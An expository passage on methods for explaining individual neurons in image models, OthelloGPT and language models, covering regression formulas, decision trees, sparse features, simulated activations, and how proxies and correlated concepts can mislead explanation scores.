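A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to an R² of about 0.14, so most of the variation in a typical neuron's activation remains unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that this is largely because many neurons have no simple explanation. For some neurons in ViT-B/16, a different kind of network called a vision transformer, the correlation was above 0.9.

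Linear Explanations scored 0.38 and CLIP-Dissect 0.19, but Linear Explanations used formulas of almost five concepts and CLIP-Dissect used single words. When *Beyond Top Activations* limited Linear Explanations to one concept, the method scored 0.24 to CLIP-Dissect's 0.19, so roughly three quarters of the gap comes from the longer formulas. Some of the lead also came from using SigLIP models both to produce the explanations and to score them, because the two models match words to images in similar ways. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the scoring model with one from the older CLIP family, the SigLIP version dropped from 0.38 to 0.30, the label version from 0.29 to 0.25 and CLIP-Dissect from 0.19 to 0.17, which still left Linear Explanations first.

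### What the coefficients mean

In the term "2.12 × lemur", 2.12 is the predicted difference in activation between a lemur and some other mammal, because every picture with the label "lemur" also counts as "mammal". Adding a lemur to a picture without any mammals changes both features, so the formula predicts a larger rise of 2.12 + 0.36 = 2.48.

The overlap between "dog", "pet" and "animal" is looser, which makes the coefficients harder to interpret. One could raise "pet" while keeping "dog" and "animal" fixed by replacing a wild animal with a cat or by putting a collar on a stray dog. If the neuron responds differently to these two changes, a single coefficient for "pet" can't describe both. If nearly all the dogs in the pictures are pets, the data also contain little information about how much of the activation to attribute to "dog" and how much to "pet". The search will often keep whichever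 word comes first and drop the other because it adds too little.

The SigLIP version produced a rather different formula for the lemur neuron:

activation ≈ 3.52 × cup + 3.20 × lemur + 2.89 × Newfoundland dog + 2.55 × spitz + 1.97 × angora + 1.32 × mammal + 0.41

In the SigLIP version, the coefficient of "lemur" for the same neuron is 1.5 times as large, and that of "mammal" is almost four times as large. Oikarinen and Weng noticed that coefficients are often higher in this version and attribute this to differences between the two sets of concept scores. For example, if SigLIP gives a clear picture of a lemur a probability of 0.6, the coefficient has to be larger to produce the same prediction. The size of a coefficient therefore depends partly on who or what scored the pictures.

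Both sets of scores contain errors. Each ImageNet picture has one class label, so a picture of a dog next to a cup may be labelled only "dog". SigLIP can recognise both, but it might also give "ski" a high probability for any snowy slope. The constants a and b correct general over- or underconfidence, but they can't correct a mistake about one concept because all the concepts share them. Such errors can move weight from a driver to its proxies, as in the noisy fits of plane and sky.

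One neuron that Oikarinen and Weng present as interpretable shows how much an explanation can depend on the method. The label version describes it as 2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47, and the SigLIP version uses "seafood", "crustacean" and "wind instrument". The description from CLIP-Dissect is "lobster", but Network Dissection gives "hand" and MILAN gives "Human hands". People hold flutes to play them and often hold up crabs or lobsters for the camera, so the neuron might respond to hands, with crustaceans and instruments as proxies. It might instead respond to jointed shapes that fingers and claws have in common, or to crustaceans and instruments separately. The label version couldn't have included "hand", because ImageNet has no such class.

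The scores differ too little between lists of concepts to help much in choosing one. The SigLIP version had an average correlation of 0.34 with only the 1,000 ImageNet class names, 0.36 with 20,000 common English words, and 0.38 with the original list. Skipping the greedy search and taking the five concepts with the highest weights also gave 0.38.

### The snow and the dogs of neuron 136

Oikarinen and Weng's best-known example is neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50. Its label-based formula begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. They also divided its activation range into eight equal bands and plotted the classes of the pictures in each band. Snow and skiing dominate the highest bands, and dog-like animals appear at lower activations. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that the neuron has "two distinct roles". The earlier methods they compared found only the snow.

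The evidence supports the claim that "snow" alone doesn't fully describe when this neuron is active. The chart on its own is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows how common dogs are among pictures with a given activation, but almost 12% of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so dogs would appear in most activation bands of most neurons. The regression is more informative on this point because it compares the activations of pictures with and without the concept.

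Snow and dogs may well be two separate drivers. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) describe single units that respond to mixtures of unrelated patterns as a known difficulty in explaining networks neuron by neuron. But snow could also be the only driver. People often photograph huskies and malamutes in snow, and ImageNet has no "snow" class. A husky in a snowy field is labeled only "husky", so a regression on the labels would credit the snow's effect to dogs. The SigLIP version can select "snow" as a concept, but it would make a similar mistake if SigLIP often missed snow behind a dog.

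A third possibility is that the two roles are related. "Dogsled" is an ImageNet class, and its pictures usually contain both dogs and snow. A neuron that helps the network recognise dogsleds might respond to either one, and most strongly to both together. Dogs and snow would then both be drivers but belong to a single role.

Recorded pictures can narrow this down. If pictures of dogs on grass and carpets activate the neuron more than other pictures without snow do, snow can't be the whole explanation. But the neuron could still be responding to something else these dogs share with the skiing pictures, such as fur or a dark shape on a plain background.

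### Human raters and resampled pictures

In 2026, *Beyond Top Activations* followed up on Linear Explanations by asking people whether the concepts were present in the pictures. Oikarinen, Weng and two colleagues kept the correlation score, which had passed the sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025). By their estimate, having people check all 50,000 pictures for one explanation would cost about $600, and most of those pictures would contain nothing relevant. They sampled mainly pictures where both the activation and SigLIP's score for the concept were far from their averages, and weighted the answers to correct for the uneven sampling.

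The raters were also wrong about 23% of the time. If a concept is present in 100 out of 10,000 pictures, such a rater will correctly mark 77 of them and wrongly mark about 2,300 others. The researchers therefore asked three people about each picture and combined their answers using Bayes' rule, with SigLIP's estimate as the starting probability. Together, the two techniques cut the cost by a factor of about 40.

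The main study covered 100 neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from ViT-B/16, with 180 pictures for each explanation. Linear Explanations, limited to one concept per neuron, did best of the five methods tested, but its average correlation was only about 0.2. Two methods that use large language models to write descriptions did no better than the simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because these methods use only the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific.

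SigLIP influenced both the explanations and the final ratings, so its use may have favoured Linear Explanations. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), also combined the ratings without SigLIP's estimate. Linear Explanations still came first, although its lead in ResNet-50 was small (0.178 to 0.158, with standard errors of about 0.01 each).

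Human ratings are a better test of whether a word describes what is in the pictures, but they don't show whether the concept causes the neuron to activate or only correlates with what does.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much a neuron's explanation varies when the probing dataset is resampled. They drew 100 resamples, ran an explanation method on each, and collected the most frequent answers until these covered at least 95 of the runs. They proved a lower bound on the probability that such a set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is on the list of candidates and that its similarity to the neuron exceeds that of every other candidate by a clear margin. Overlapping concepts such as "dog" and "pet" may leave no such margin, and the first assumption fails if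 the concept that drives the neuron is not on the list.

The same paper gives the example of a chest X-ray network in which a neuron seems to represent cloudy areas of the lung but actually responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. Resampling might not expose the mistake. If the sickest patients in the dataset all came from that hospital, the same would be true in every resample, and "lung opacity" could be the best match in all 100 runs.

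## Rules fitted to the neurons of a model that plays Othello

Explanations of image neurons depend on concept scores that a person or another model gave to the pictures, and those scores contain errors. In the board game Othello, a short program can replay the moves and work out exactly which squares are empty and who owns each disc. A concept that merely correlates with a neuron's activation therefore can't gain weight in an explanation just because the concept that drives the neuron was measured badly. Researchers also know in advance from the rules of the game which combinations of squares matter.

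In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, reduce the rules for a legal move to three. The square must be empty, it must be the player's turn, and the new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The line can run along a row, column or diagonal. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

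OthelloGPT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input is only a list of moves, such as D3 and E3, with no description of the board or the rules. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that its top prediction is a legal move in 99.94% of positions. Its lower-ranked predictions are less reliable late in the game, and Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves reaches 7.1% by move 58.

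Since the legal moves depend on who owns which disc, researchers looked for a representation of the board inside the model. At each move, the model has an internal vector of 512 numbers, which every layer takes as input and adds to. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) applied linear probes to this vector and recovered the state of each square with 99% accuracy. The states have to be labeled "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than black, white and empty.

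Exact features can still be correlated. Every new disc must touch a disc already on the board, so a disc near the edge usually has others between it and the centre. Some features are equivalent by definition. Outside the four centre squares, "B4 is occupied" means the same as "someone has played B4".

### One neuron and the neuron that inhibits it

In 2024, a group of researchers reported that many neurons in OthelloGPT behave like if-then rules. Their best-documented example is L1N421, which is neuron 421 in layer 1 (the second layer, because the numbering starts at 0). The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* started from one position in one game, where the model's internal record of square C4 went from undecided to "theirs" between layers 0 and 1. Part of the change came from L1N421, which seems to follow this rule:

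if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs"

The rule is a reasonable guess. The four squares lie in a line, so a player who has just played A4 may well have captured the discs next to it. Those discs are then "theirs" from the next player's point of view.

In a sample of 50 games, the neuron fired whenever a player took A4, except in six games where B4 or C4 was still empty. In seven other games, it fired even though at least one of B4 and C4 was "mine" after the move. This pushed the record in the wrong direction, and later layers corrected the error.

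Only those seven games rule out a very similar explanation, that L1N421 fires when A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are both "theirs". That rule is correct in the 37 games in which both squares were "theirs" and the six in which the neuron stayed silent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted firings that are real with the share of real firings that the rule predicts, would be 0.91 out of 1. A researcher could easily accept the rule because of that score, even though the neuron fired no matter who owned the discs.

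The case study also covers what keeps L1N421 silent. L0N377, a neuron in layer 0, strongly inhibits L1N421 and fires when a player takes A4 before anyone has played B4. Three attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier moves, switch L0N377 off if B4 has already been played. This inhibition explains five of the six games in which L1N421 stayed silent. In the sixth, the empty square was C4, and the case study doesn't cover the mechanism for C4.

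Following the signal through the weights explains the neuron causally, but it only partly explains the model. The rule explains 20–25% of the change in the record of C4 in the original position. The case study conjectures that the model works out the board by adding up many such rules.

The 2024 study found neurons in later layers that respond to arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. For each of 610 neurons, a list of such arrangements predicted its firing with an F1 score above 0.99.

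### A decision tree for each neuron

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) described neurons in image and language models with logical combinations of concepts. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used decision trees to find rules for OthelloGPT's neurons.

A decision tree predicts an activation by checking one feature at a time, and the result of each check determines which feature comes next. Singh and colleagues allowed at most four checks. The tree then predicts the average activation of all the training positions that gave the same results. They trained the trees on 6,000 games with 320 yes-or-no features:

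- whether each square is mine, theirs or empty (64 × 3)
- which square the last move was on (64)
- which discs the last move flipped (64)

A path through the tree that ends in a high activation can be written as a rule, such as "C0 is empty and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", which describes a diagonal that makes C0 a legal move. A neuron's full description joins several such rules with "or". If a path checks that E2 is not theirs and then that it is not empty, Singh and colleagues rewrite the two checks as "E2 is mine". This is equivalent because every square is either mine, theirs or empty.

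In layer 5, the trees reached an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Singh and colleagues compared the trees with two simpler methods that used the same features. The trees had a higher R² than lasso and a higher F1 than RIPPER, an older algorithm that learns if-then rules and predicts only whether a neuron is on or off.

Lasso is at a disadvantage here because a weighted sum can't express "and". Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when three squares are all in the right state and 0 otherwise, and each square is in the right state in a third of positions, independently of the others. The best weighted sum of the three conditions has an R² of only 0.23, while a tree with three checks has an R² of 1. The trees' better fit is therefore good evidence that many of these neurons respond to combinations of conditions, but weaker evidence that the trees contain the right conditions.

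The 1,135 layer-5 neurons below the cut-off may also follow rules. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may miss rules with five or more conditions. For example, a move that traps four discs in a line depends on six squares, and a tree with four checks can't test them all.

Singh and colleagues also compared the features in each fit with features identified from the neuron's weights. The linear probes give a direction in the model's internal vector for each possible state of each square. Singh and colleagues measured how closely a neuron's input weights lined up with each direction and kept the features that stood out by more than two standard deviations. The trees' most important features overlapped with this set more than those of lasso or RIPPER did. This overlap is stronger evidence for the trees than another good fit would be, because the input weights help determine the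 activation. However, the comparison isn't fully independent of the recorded games, because the probes were also fitted to recorded games.

### The true board and the board inside the model

Singh and colleagues also trained trees on the model's internal board, as read by the probes, instead of the true board, and these trees did about as well. The two sets of features agree on almost every square in almost every position, so a good fit can't show which set the neuron responds to.

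The true board can't act on a neuron directly, because the model receives only moves. If "D1 is theirs" affects a neuron in layer 5, it does so through something earlier layers computed from the moves. That could be the internal record of D1 or something else that usually goes with it. For example, the neuron might respond to who originally placed the disc on D1 rather than to who owns it now. *How High Is 0.6?* tests board probes against a simplified board where every disc keeps its original colour. The original owner isn't among the 320 features, so a tree would probably use "D1 is theirs" as the nearest substitute.

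Recorded games could expose some of these gaps, since different sequences of moves can give identical values on all 320 features but different activations. Cao and colleagues cite research in which a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games predicted different moves for the same board depending on the opening. The version trained on random games did not, but its individual neurons could still activate differently.

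### Replacing neurons with their trees

Singh and colleagues then replaced the neurons that had an R² above 0.7 in the running model with the outputs of the trees fitted to them, several layers at a time. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, and its output probabilities changed little. Setting the same neurons to their average activations, or removing them, caused a sharp drop in performance, especially in layers 5 and 6.

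As with ResNet-50, a successful replacement doesn't show what makes the neurons fire. Here the trees even bypass the model's internal record of the board, because they take the true board from a separate program.

An explanation that predicts neurons less well can even do better in a replacement test. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to decide whether a logical formula with five true-or-false variables can be satisfied. They explained 34 of its neurons in terms of which of the 32 possible assignments of true and false satisfy the formula. One set of explanations were decision trees. A simpler set listed assignments for each neuron and predicted that the neuron would fire if any of them satisfied the formula.

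| Explanation | Formulas with at least one neuron predicted wrongly | Formulas where replacement changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |

The percentages are upper ends of confidence intervals. The simple lists were clearly worse at predicting when the neurons fire, but they preserved the model's answers better. In this model, one strongly active neuron among the 34 is enough to produce the answer "satisfiable", so many mistakes about individual neurons don't change the output. The same may be true of OthelloGPT if several neurons support the same move.

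### Removing the neurons that match a rule

Singh and colleagues' more specific experiment tests one rule at a time. For each of the 60 squares a player can take, they chose two three-square patterns that each make that move legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly made one the target and the other the control. They then set to zero all the neurons whose trees predict firing on the target pattern, both in positions where only the target pattern was present and in positions where only the control pattern was.

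If the neurons support the move specifically along the target line, removing them should reduce the move's probability much more in the first group of positions. It did, though the size of the difference depends heavily on the measure.

| Effect on the move's probability | Target, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall, in percentage points | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
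| Share of cases below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Share of cases below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Share of cases below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The most striking comparison, 7.7% against 0.76%, uses the strictest cut-off and leaves out the 12 squares next to the centre. Singh and colleagues dropped those squares for this analysis after seeing weak results there, and they suspect that the neurons for them have more behaviour in common. Over all 60 squares, the ratio is about four instead of ten, and the average fall in probability is less than twice as large for targets as for controls. Even on the other 48 squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the target cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model has other ways of predicting these moves that their method misses.

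These results are good evidence that the selected neurons help to produce the moves their rules describe. Singh and colleagues also take them as evidence that the neurons "causally implement the behaviors their decision trees describe", which is only partly justified because the experiment never changes a square on the board. Setting a neuron to zero has little effect when its activation is already close to zero, so the larger effect in target positions partly reflects the neurons' higher activation there, which the trees had already established from recorded games.

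As with the ski-resort neurons, removing a neuron doesn't show what it responds to. A neuron might respond to who originally placed the disc on E2, with "E2 is mine" appearing in its tree only as a substitute. Removing that neuron could have much the same effect as removing one that does respond to "E2 is mine".

### The missing test: changing one square

Testing whether E2 causes the neuron to activate requires changing E2 without changing the other squares. This is hard to do through the input, because changing one move in the list usually alters several squares and may make later moves illegal.

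Lee and colleagues have a method that could solve this problem. They edit the model's internal record of a square directly:

new vector = h + α × w / ‖w‖

Here h is the model's internal vector, w is the probe's direction for the desired state of the square, and α sets the strength of the edit. They also developed a second version that builds the edit from separate representations of squares and colours. In 1,000 test positions, they changed a disc's owner or removed the disc, choosing only edits that left a possible board and changed which moves were legal. With both versions, the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board with almost no errors, even when they edited several squares at once. They tried ten strengths for each edit in each position, so the result shows that a suitable edit exists but doesn't show that one fixed strength always works.

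Lee and colleagues recorded the predicted moves but not the activations of individual neurons. Singh and colleagues recorded the effects of neurons but did not edit squares. Combining the two methods, by editing squares and recording the activations of individual neurons, would test the rules directly.

If a neuron's tree predicts firing when C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, the experimenter would take positions where all three conditions hold, change the record of E2 to "theirs" and see whether the activation falls. Changing it to "empty" would be a separate test, since a neuron might distinguish occupied squares from empty ones regardless of who owns them, as L1N421 seems to do. The experimenter would also edit the record of a square that the tree doesn't mention but that is usually occupied in these positions, such as the next one along the diagonal. If the rule is right, this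 edit should barely change the activation. In positions where only the E2 condition fails, changing the record of E2 to "mine" should make the neuron fire.

If an edit to E2 didn't change the neuron's activation, "E2 is mine" might be a proxy for what the neuron responds to, or the neuron might depend on a second record of E2 that the edit left unchanged. Singh and colleagues have some evidence against a second record. They removed the probes' directions from the internal vector after layer 5 and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is no better than guessing among three states. This rules out a second record that a linear probe could find at that point in the model, but earlier layers might already have combined several squares into a signal such as "C0 is legal along this diagonal".

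The choice of which layer to edit also matters. If the edit comes immediately before the neuron's own layer, its effect on the neuron's total input follows almost entirely from the neuron's weights, so the test partly repeats the comparison with the weights. An earlier edit can also affect the neuron through the layers in between, but those layers may undo the edit by recomputing the square's state from the list of moves.

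### Sparse units in a smaller Othello model

Many neurons may have no short rule because they respond to several unrelated things. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to separate these responses in a six-layer model that plays on a 6 × 6 board. Zhang replaced each layer's neurons with a trained substitute that has 8,192 units, often called sparse features. Only about 10 to 30 of these units are active at once in every layer but the last. The model was almost as accurate with the substitutes as without them.

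Zhang then fitted decision trees to these units, with up to ten checks and about 700 yes-or-no features, including the order of earlier moves and the number of legal moves. In layer 0, 58.1% of the units had an F1 score above 0.99. Many follow very simple rules, such as "no one has played position 8 yet". The share fell to 16.7% in layer 1 and kept falling, to 1.8% in layer 5. Another 69% of the units in layer 5 scored between 0.90 and 0.99, but Zhang describes most of their trees as too complex for people to understand.

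Zhang suggests that Singh and colleagues got lower scores because single neurons mix several meanings. That may be right, but the two studies also differ in board size, features, tree depth and measure of fit. Zhang also balanced the positive and negative examples for each unit, which makes high F1 scores easier to reach. For example, a tree that identifies every position where a unit is active, but also wrongly flags 1% of the other positions, has an F1 score of 0.995 on balanced data. If the unit is active in 1% of all positions, the same tree's F1 score over all positions is 0.67.

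To find out why some trees failed, Zhang compared them with random forests, which combine the predictions of 100 trees. For 13.1% of the units in these substitutes, neither method reached an F1 score of 0.9. The figure was 20.0% for a second kind of sparse unit, trained to reconstruct the model's whole internal vector. Zhang concludes that the 700 features don't adequately describe what these units respond to. Because the list of moves completely determines every activation, a missing feature would make the rule shorter rather than add information.

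Zhang also ran six interventions, all in a single game. In the first, the last move was 32, and Zhang swapped the activations of two layer-0 units, one for "the last move was 32" and one for "the last move was 18". The probability of a move that would be legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%, while the probability of the moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. In another, Zhang zeroed nine layer-4 units whose rules were all about the opponent's disc on position 8. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, and zeroing an unrelated unit did not have this effect. The same intervention in layers 2 and 3 did almost nothing, perhaps because later layers recovered the information.

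In these examples, the units affect later layers much as their labels would suggest. This is stronger evidence than showing that the units matter, but it concerns only what happens after a unit fires, not what makes it fire. The unit labelled "the last move was 18" is unlikely to be responding to a proxy, because it is in the first layer and the last move is part of the input. The nine units in layer 4 come after much more computation, so their labels depend more on the trees.

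### Flips that the rules did not reproduce

Singh and colleagues mention a 2025 project as a limit on their account, because it found a mechanism that doesn't consist of rules in single neurons. In that project, attention heads seemed to copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that had flipped the disc. A simplified version of this mechanism matched the real attention layers on the owner of an occupied square 82% of the time.

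The same project tested whether individual neurons carry out the flips. Each candidate rule specified a square, a direction and a number of discs to flip. The researcher assigned a neuron to a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. For each move, the researcher then kept the activations of the neurons in a layer whose rules applied and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. If the rules were right, the neurons that were kept should have been enough to update the model's internal record of which discs had flipped.

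Replacing only the neurons that didn't match a rule gave no better results than replacing every neuron in the layer, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that few were replaced. The researcher had expected the test to succeed, because single neurons had flipped the right discs in two examples, but called the result mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules.

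"Mild" seems right because the test covered only one family of rules about flipping, and the neurons that Singh and colleagues describe best are mostly in layers 5 and 6, where they help compute which moves are legal. The matching step was also purely correlational, so the researcher may have kept the wrong neurons and replaced some that do the flipping.

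## What accurate prediction on new data establishes

A regression or decision tree needs features that someone has already scored. Ordinary text doesn't come with these, so researchers who study language models often have a second language model describe a neuron in words. They then use the description to predict the neuron's activations on text that wasn't used to write the description.

### Simulated activations

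Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* and applied it to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. GPT-4, a much larger model, reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation on each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator, using only the explanation to predict the activation on each token of a new passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

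The OpenAI team released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) add in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that scores are lower in deeper layers and drop sharply when the explained model is larger.

Most neurons rarely fire, so a random sample of passages may contain no strong activations. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of top-activating and random passages, but an explanation that is too broad can easily score well on this mixture. In an example from EleutherAI, a research group, a unit fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but the explanation is "the word 'stop'".

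Suppose that a unit is either on or off, and is on only for "stop" after "don't" or "won't", while the explanation predicts that it is on for every "stop". If one "stop" in five follows "don't" or "won't", the explanation has a correlation of about √0.2 = 0.45 with the unit over ordinary text. Now score it on 25 top-activating passages, which all contain "don't stop", and 25 random ones. If one passage in 100 contains "stop" in some other context, there is a 78% chance that none of the 25 random passages does, in which case the explanation gets a perfect score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that scores on random text alone are significantly lower than scores on the mixture, and treats random text as the truer test.

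Researchers still use simulation. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) split each neuron's explanation into several because many neurons respond to unrelated things. They found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in two smaller models. Their average scores in the twelve layers they tested range from 0.39 to 0.66, which corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.15 to 0.44.

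Liu and colleagues also improve the explanations in up to five rounds. In each round, a language model proposes eight new versions and they keep the highest-scoring one. This raised the average scores by 0.05 to 0.10. They score the versions on held-out text, which they had set aside earlier. But after that text has been used to choose among up to forty versions, it is no longer new data for testing the chosen one. Unless the final scores come from other passages, part of the improvement may be luck.

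*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a simpler score. A language model describes a neuron, then sorts 20 held-out passages into ten that activate it and ten that don't. Average accuracy was 86.6% for a network in which only a few neurons can be active at once, and 66.7% for an ordinary network of the same width. As with Zhang's balanced examples, the even split makes the task easier than predicting the neuron's activity in ordinary text. If a neuron is active in 1% of passages, and its explanation correctly classifies 86.6% of both the active and the inactive passages, only about 6% of the passages that fit the explanation will activate the neuron.

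In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it had explained what neurons do without explaining the mechanisms behind that behavior. Even high-scoring explanations could therefore do very badly on unusual text, "since they are simply describing a correlation". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found high error rates even among the most confident explanations, and little or no evidence that the neurons play the causal role described.

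### Overfitting, chance and proxies

Held-out data guards against explanations that fit only the inputs they came from. Suppose a researcher compares a neuron with 1,000 unrelated concepts, using 100 inputs. Each correlation will differ from zero by about 0.1 by chance, and the largest of the 1,000 will typically be about 0.32. On new inputs, that concept's correlation will be close to zero on average. If a correlation of 0.32 holds up on 10,000 new inputs, it can't be this kind of chance result, because chance deviations would then be only about 0.01. The same test detects a regression or tree with so many adjustable parts that it has memorised its data.

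Proxies still predict the activation on new data because their correlation with it is real. New pictures from the same source as the old ones show planes against the sky just as often. For the neuron that computes a = 2D, the regression on the proxy P alone has an R² of 0.81 on the probing dataset and will have about the same R² on any new data of the same kind.

A wrong explanation can even score higher than the correct one on held-out data. In the example with the missing driver E, the wrong regression, on D and P, has a higher R² (0.89) than the correct one, on D alone (0.80). Both values hold on new data, so a larger test set makes a researcher who chooses by held-out score more likely to choose the wrong regression.

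### A guarantee about similarity

Yan and colleagues turned the argument about chance into a theorem. They start from any measure of similarity between a neuron and a concept, such as accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron is on when the concept is present and off when it is absent. Each concept has a true accuracy over all the inputs that the dataset represents, and an estimated accuracy on the n inputs in the dataset. With probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's estimate is within r of its true value, where

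r = √( ln(2 × number of concepts / δ) / 2n )

The proof begins with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent yes-or-no results is likely to be from its expected value. To cover all the concepts at once, Yan and colleagues divide the permitted probability of error equally among them. With 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, each estimate may miss by more than r with a probability of at most 0.05 / 1,000, or one in 20,000. With 10,000 inputs, this gives

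r = √( ln(40,000) / 20,000 ) = 0.023

Every estimated accuracy is therefore within about 2.3 percentage points of the true accuracy. The concept with the highest estimate could be overrated by that much, and the concept with the highest true accuracy could be underrated by as much, so the first could be at most about 4.6 points less accurate than the second.

A guarantee of 4.6 percentage points is too coarse to separate concepts that nearly always occur together. If "plane" and "plane in the sky" differ only on the 1% of inputs that show planes on the ground, their accuracies can differ by at most one point. Tightening the guarantee for the highest-scoring concept to one point would take about 212,000 inputs.

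A direct comparison needs far less data. Among 10,000 pictures, about 100 would show planes on the ground, and a researcher could check whether the neuron fires on those. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not use relations between concepts, and using them would help here. But the comparison is possible only if the dataset contains planes on the ground.

Accuracy is also a weak standard for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron is on for 5% of inputs, an explanation that never predicts firing is 95% accurate. Measures that ignore inputs where the neuron and the concept are both off avoid this problem, but they have fewer inputs to work with. The overlap measure, for example, divides the number of inputs where both are on by the number where at least one is. If at least one is on in 7% of the 10,000 inputs, the effective sample is 700 and r rises from 2.3 points to 8.7. AUROC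 measures how well the activation ranks inputs with the concept above inputs without it. For a concept present in one input in 1,000, its r is 0.73, so the guarantee is empty, because guessing scores 0.5 and the maximum is 1.

Yan and colleagues guarantee a property they call "faithfulness", which they first describe as whether a concept captures the neuron's underlying function and then reduce to whether the concept's similarity to the neuron is truly high. Under this definition, a proxy that always accompanies the feature driving the neuron is exactly as faithful as that feature. In their example of an X-ray neuron that responds to a hospital's markings, "lung opacity" would count as faithful if the markings appeared on all images of cloudy lungs and no others.

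Their resampling test, known as a bootstrap, concerns stability, meaning whether a method keeps giving the same answer. Its guarantee depends on how far the right concept leads the other candidates. If similarity is accuracy and the lead is Δ, the probability that one run picks the wrong concept is at most

p = 2 × number of concepts × exp(−nΔ² / 2)

With 1,000 concepts and 10,000 inputs, a lead of five points gives p = 0.007. A lead of one point gives a value above 1, which is uninformative. The proof also assumes the runs are independent, although they all reuse the same dataset.

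On ResNet-50, Yan and colleagues found that Network Dissection, which uses images with outlined objects, gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, which sometimes chose abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Instability is a good reason to distrust a label, but a label may be stable only because it names a proxy that occurs together with the neuron's actual driver throughout the dataset.

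### Testing the scores

Before trusting a high score, researchers can check whether a worse explanation would have scored lower. Oikarinen and colleagues ran such checks on 18 scoring methods. Their first example uses six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on pets.

| Explanation | Share of firing pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that fire | Overlap |
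|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a neuron activates on all pictures of pets and on nothing else. The share of activating pictures that fit the explanation is 100% for both "pet" and "animal", so it can't distinguish them. The common practice of showing people only the most activating pictures measures only this share. The share of pictures fitting the explanation that activate the neuron is 100% for both "pet" and "dog", so it can't distinguish those two. Only "pet" gets a perfect score when we measure the overlap between the pictures that activate the neuron and the pictures that fit the explanation.

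Oikarinen and colleagues generalise the example by corrupting the labels of a neuron's correct concept. In one test they delete a random half of the positive labels, which makes the concept too narrow. In the other they double the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. They run the tests on real vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

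Only five of the 18 passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the overlap measure and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall at every cut-off. Correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs failed. When the labels became too broad, the correlation score fell for only 60% of the real neurons, compared with 99.9% when the inputs came from the whole dataset. This is the same "stop" problem, and it affects the mixed scores from 2023.

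Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient. Their framework also shows why no score of this type can be sufficient. Every score in it is a function of two lists, the neuron's activation on each input and the concept's label on each input. If "plane" and "open sky" have the same labels throughout a dataset, they get the same result from all 18 scores and from any other score that uses only these lists. A good score penalises "open sky" for each picture of open sky on which the neuron is inactive, but only if the dataset contains such pictures.

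### Changing the dataset

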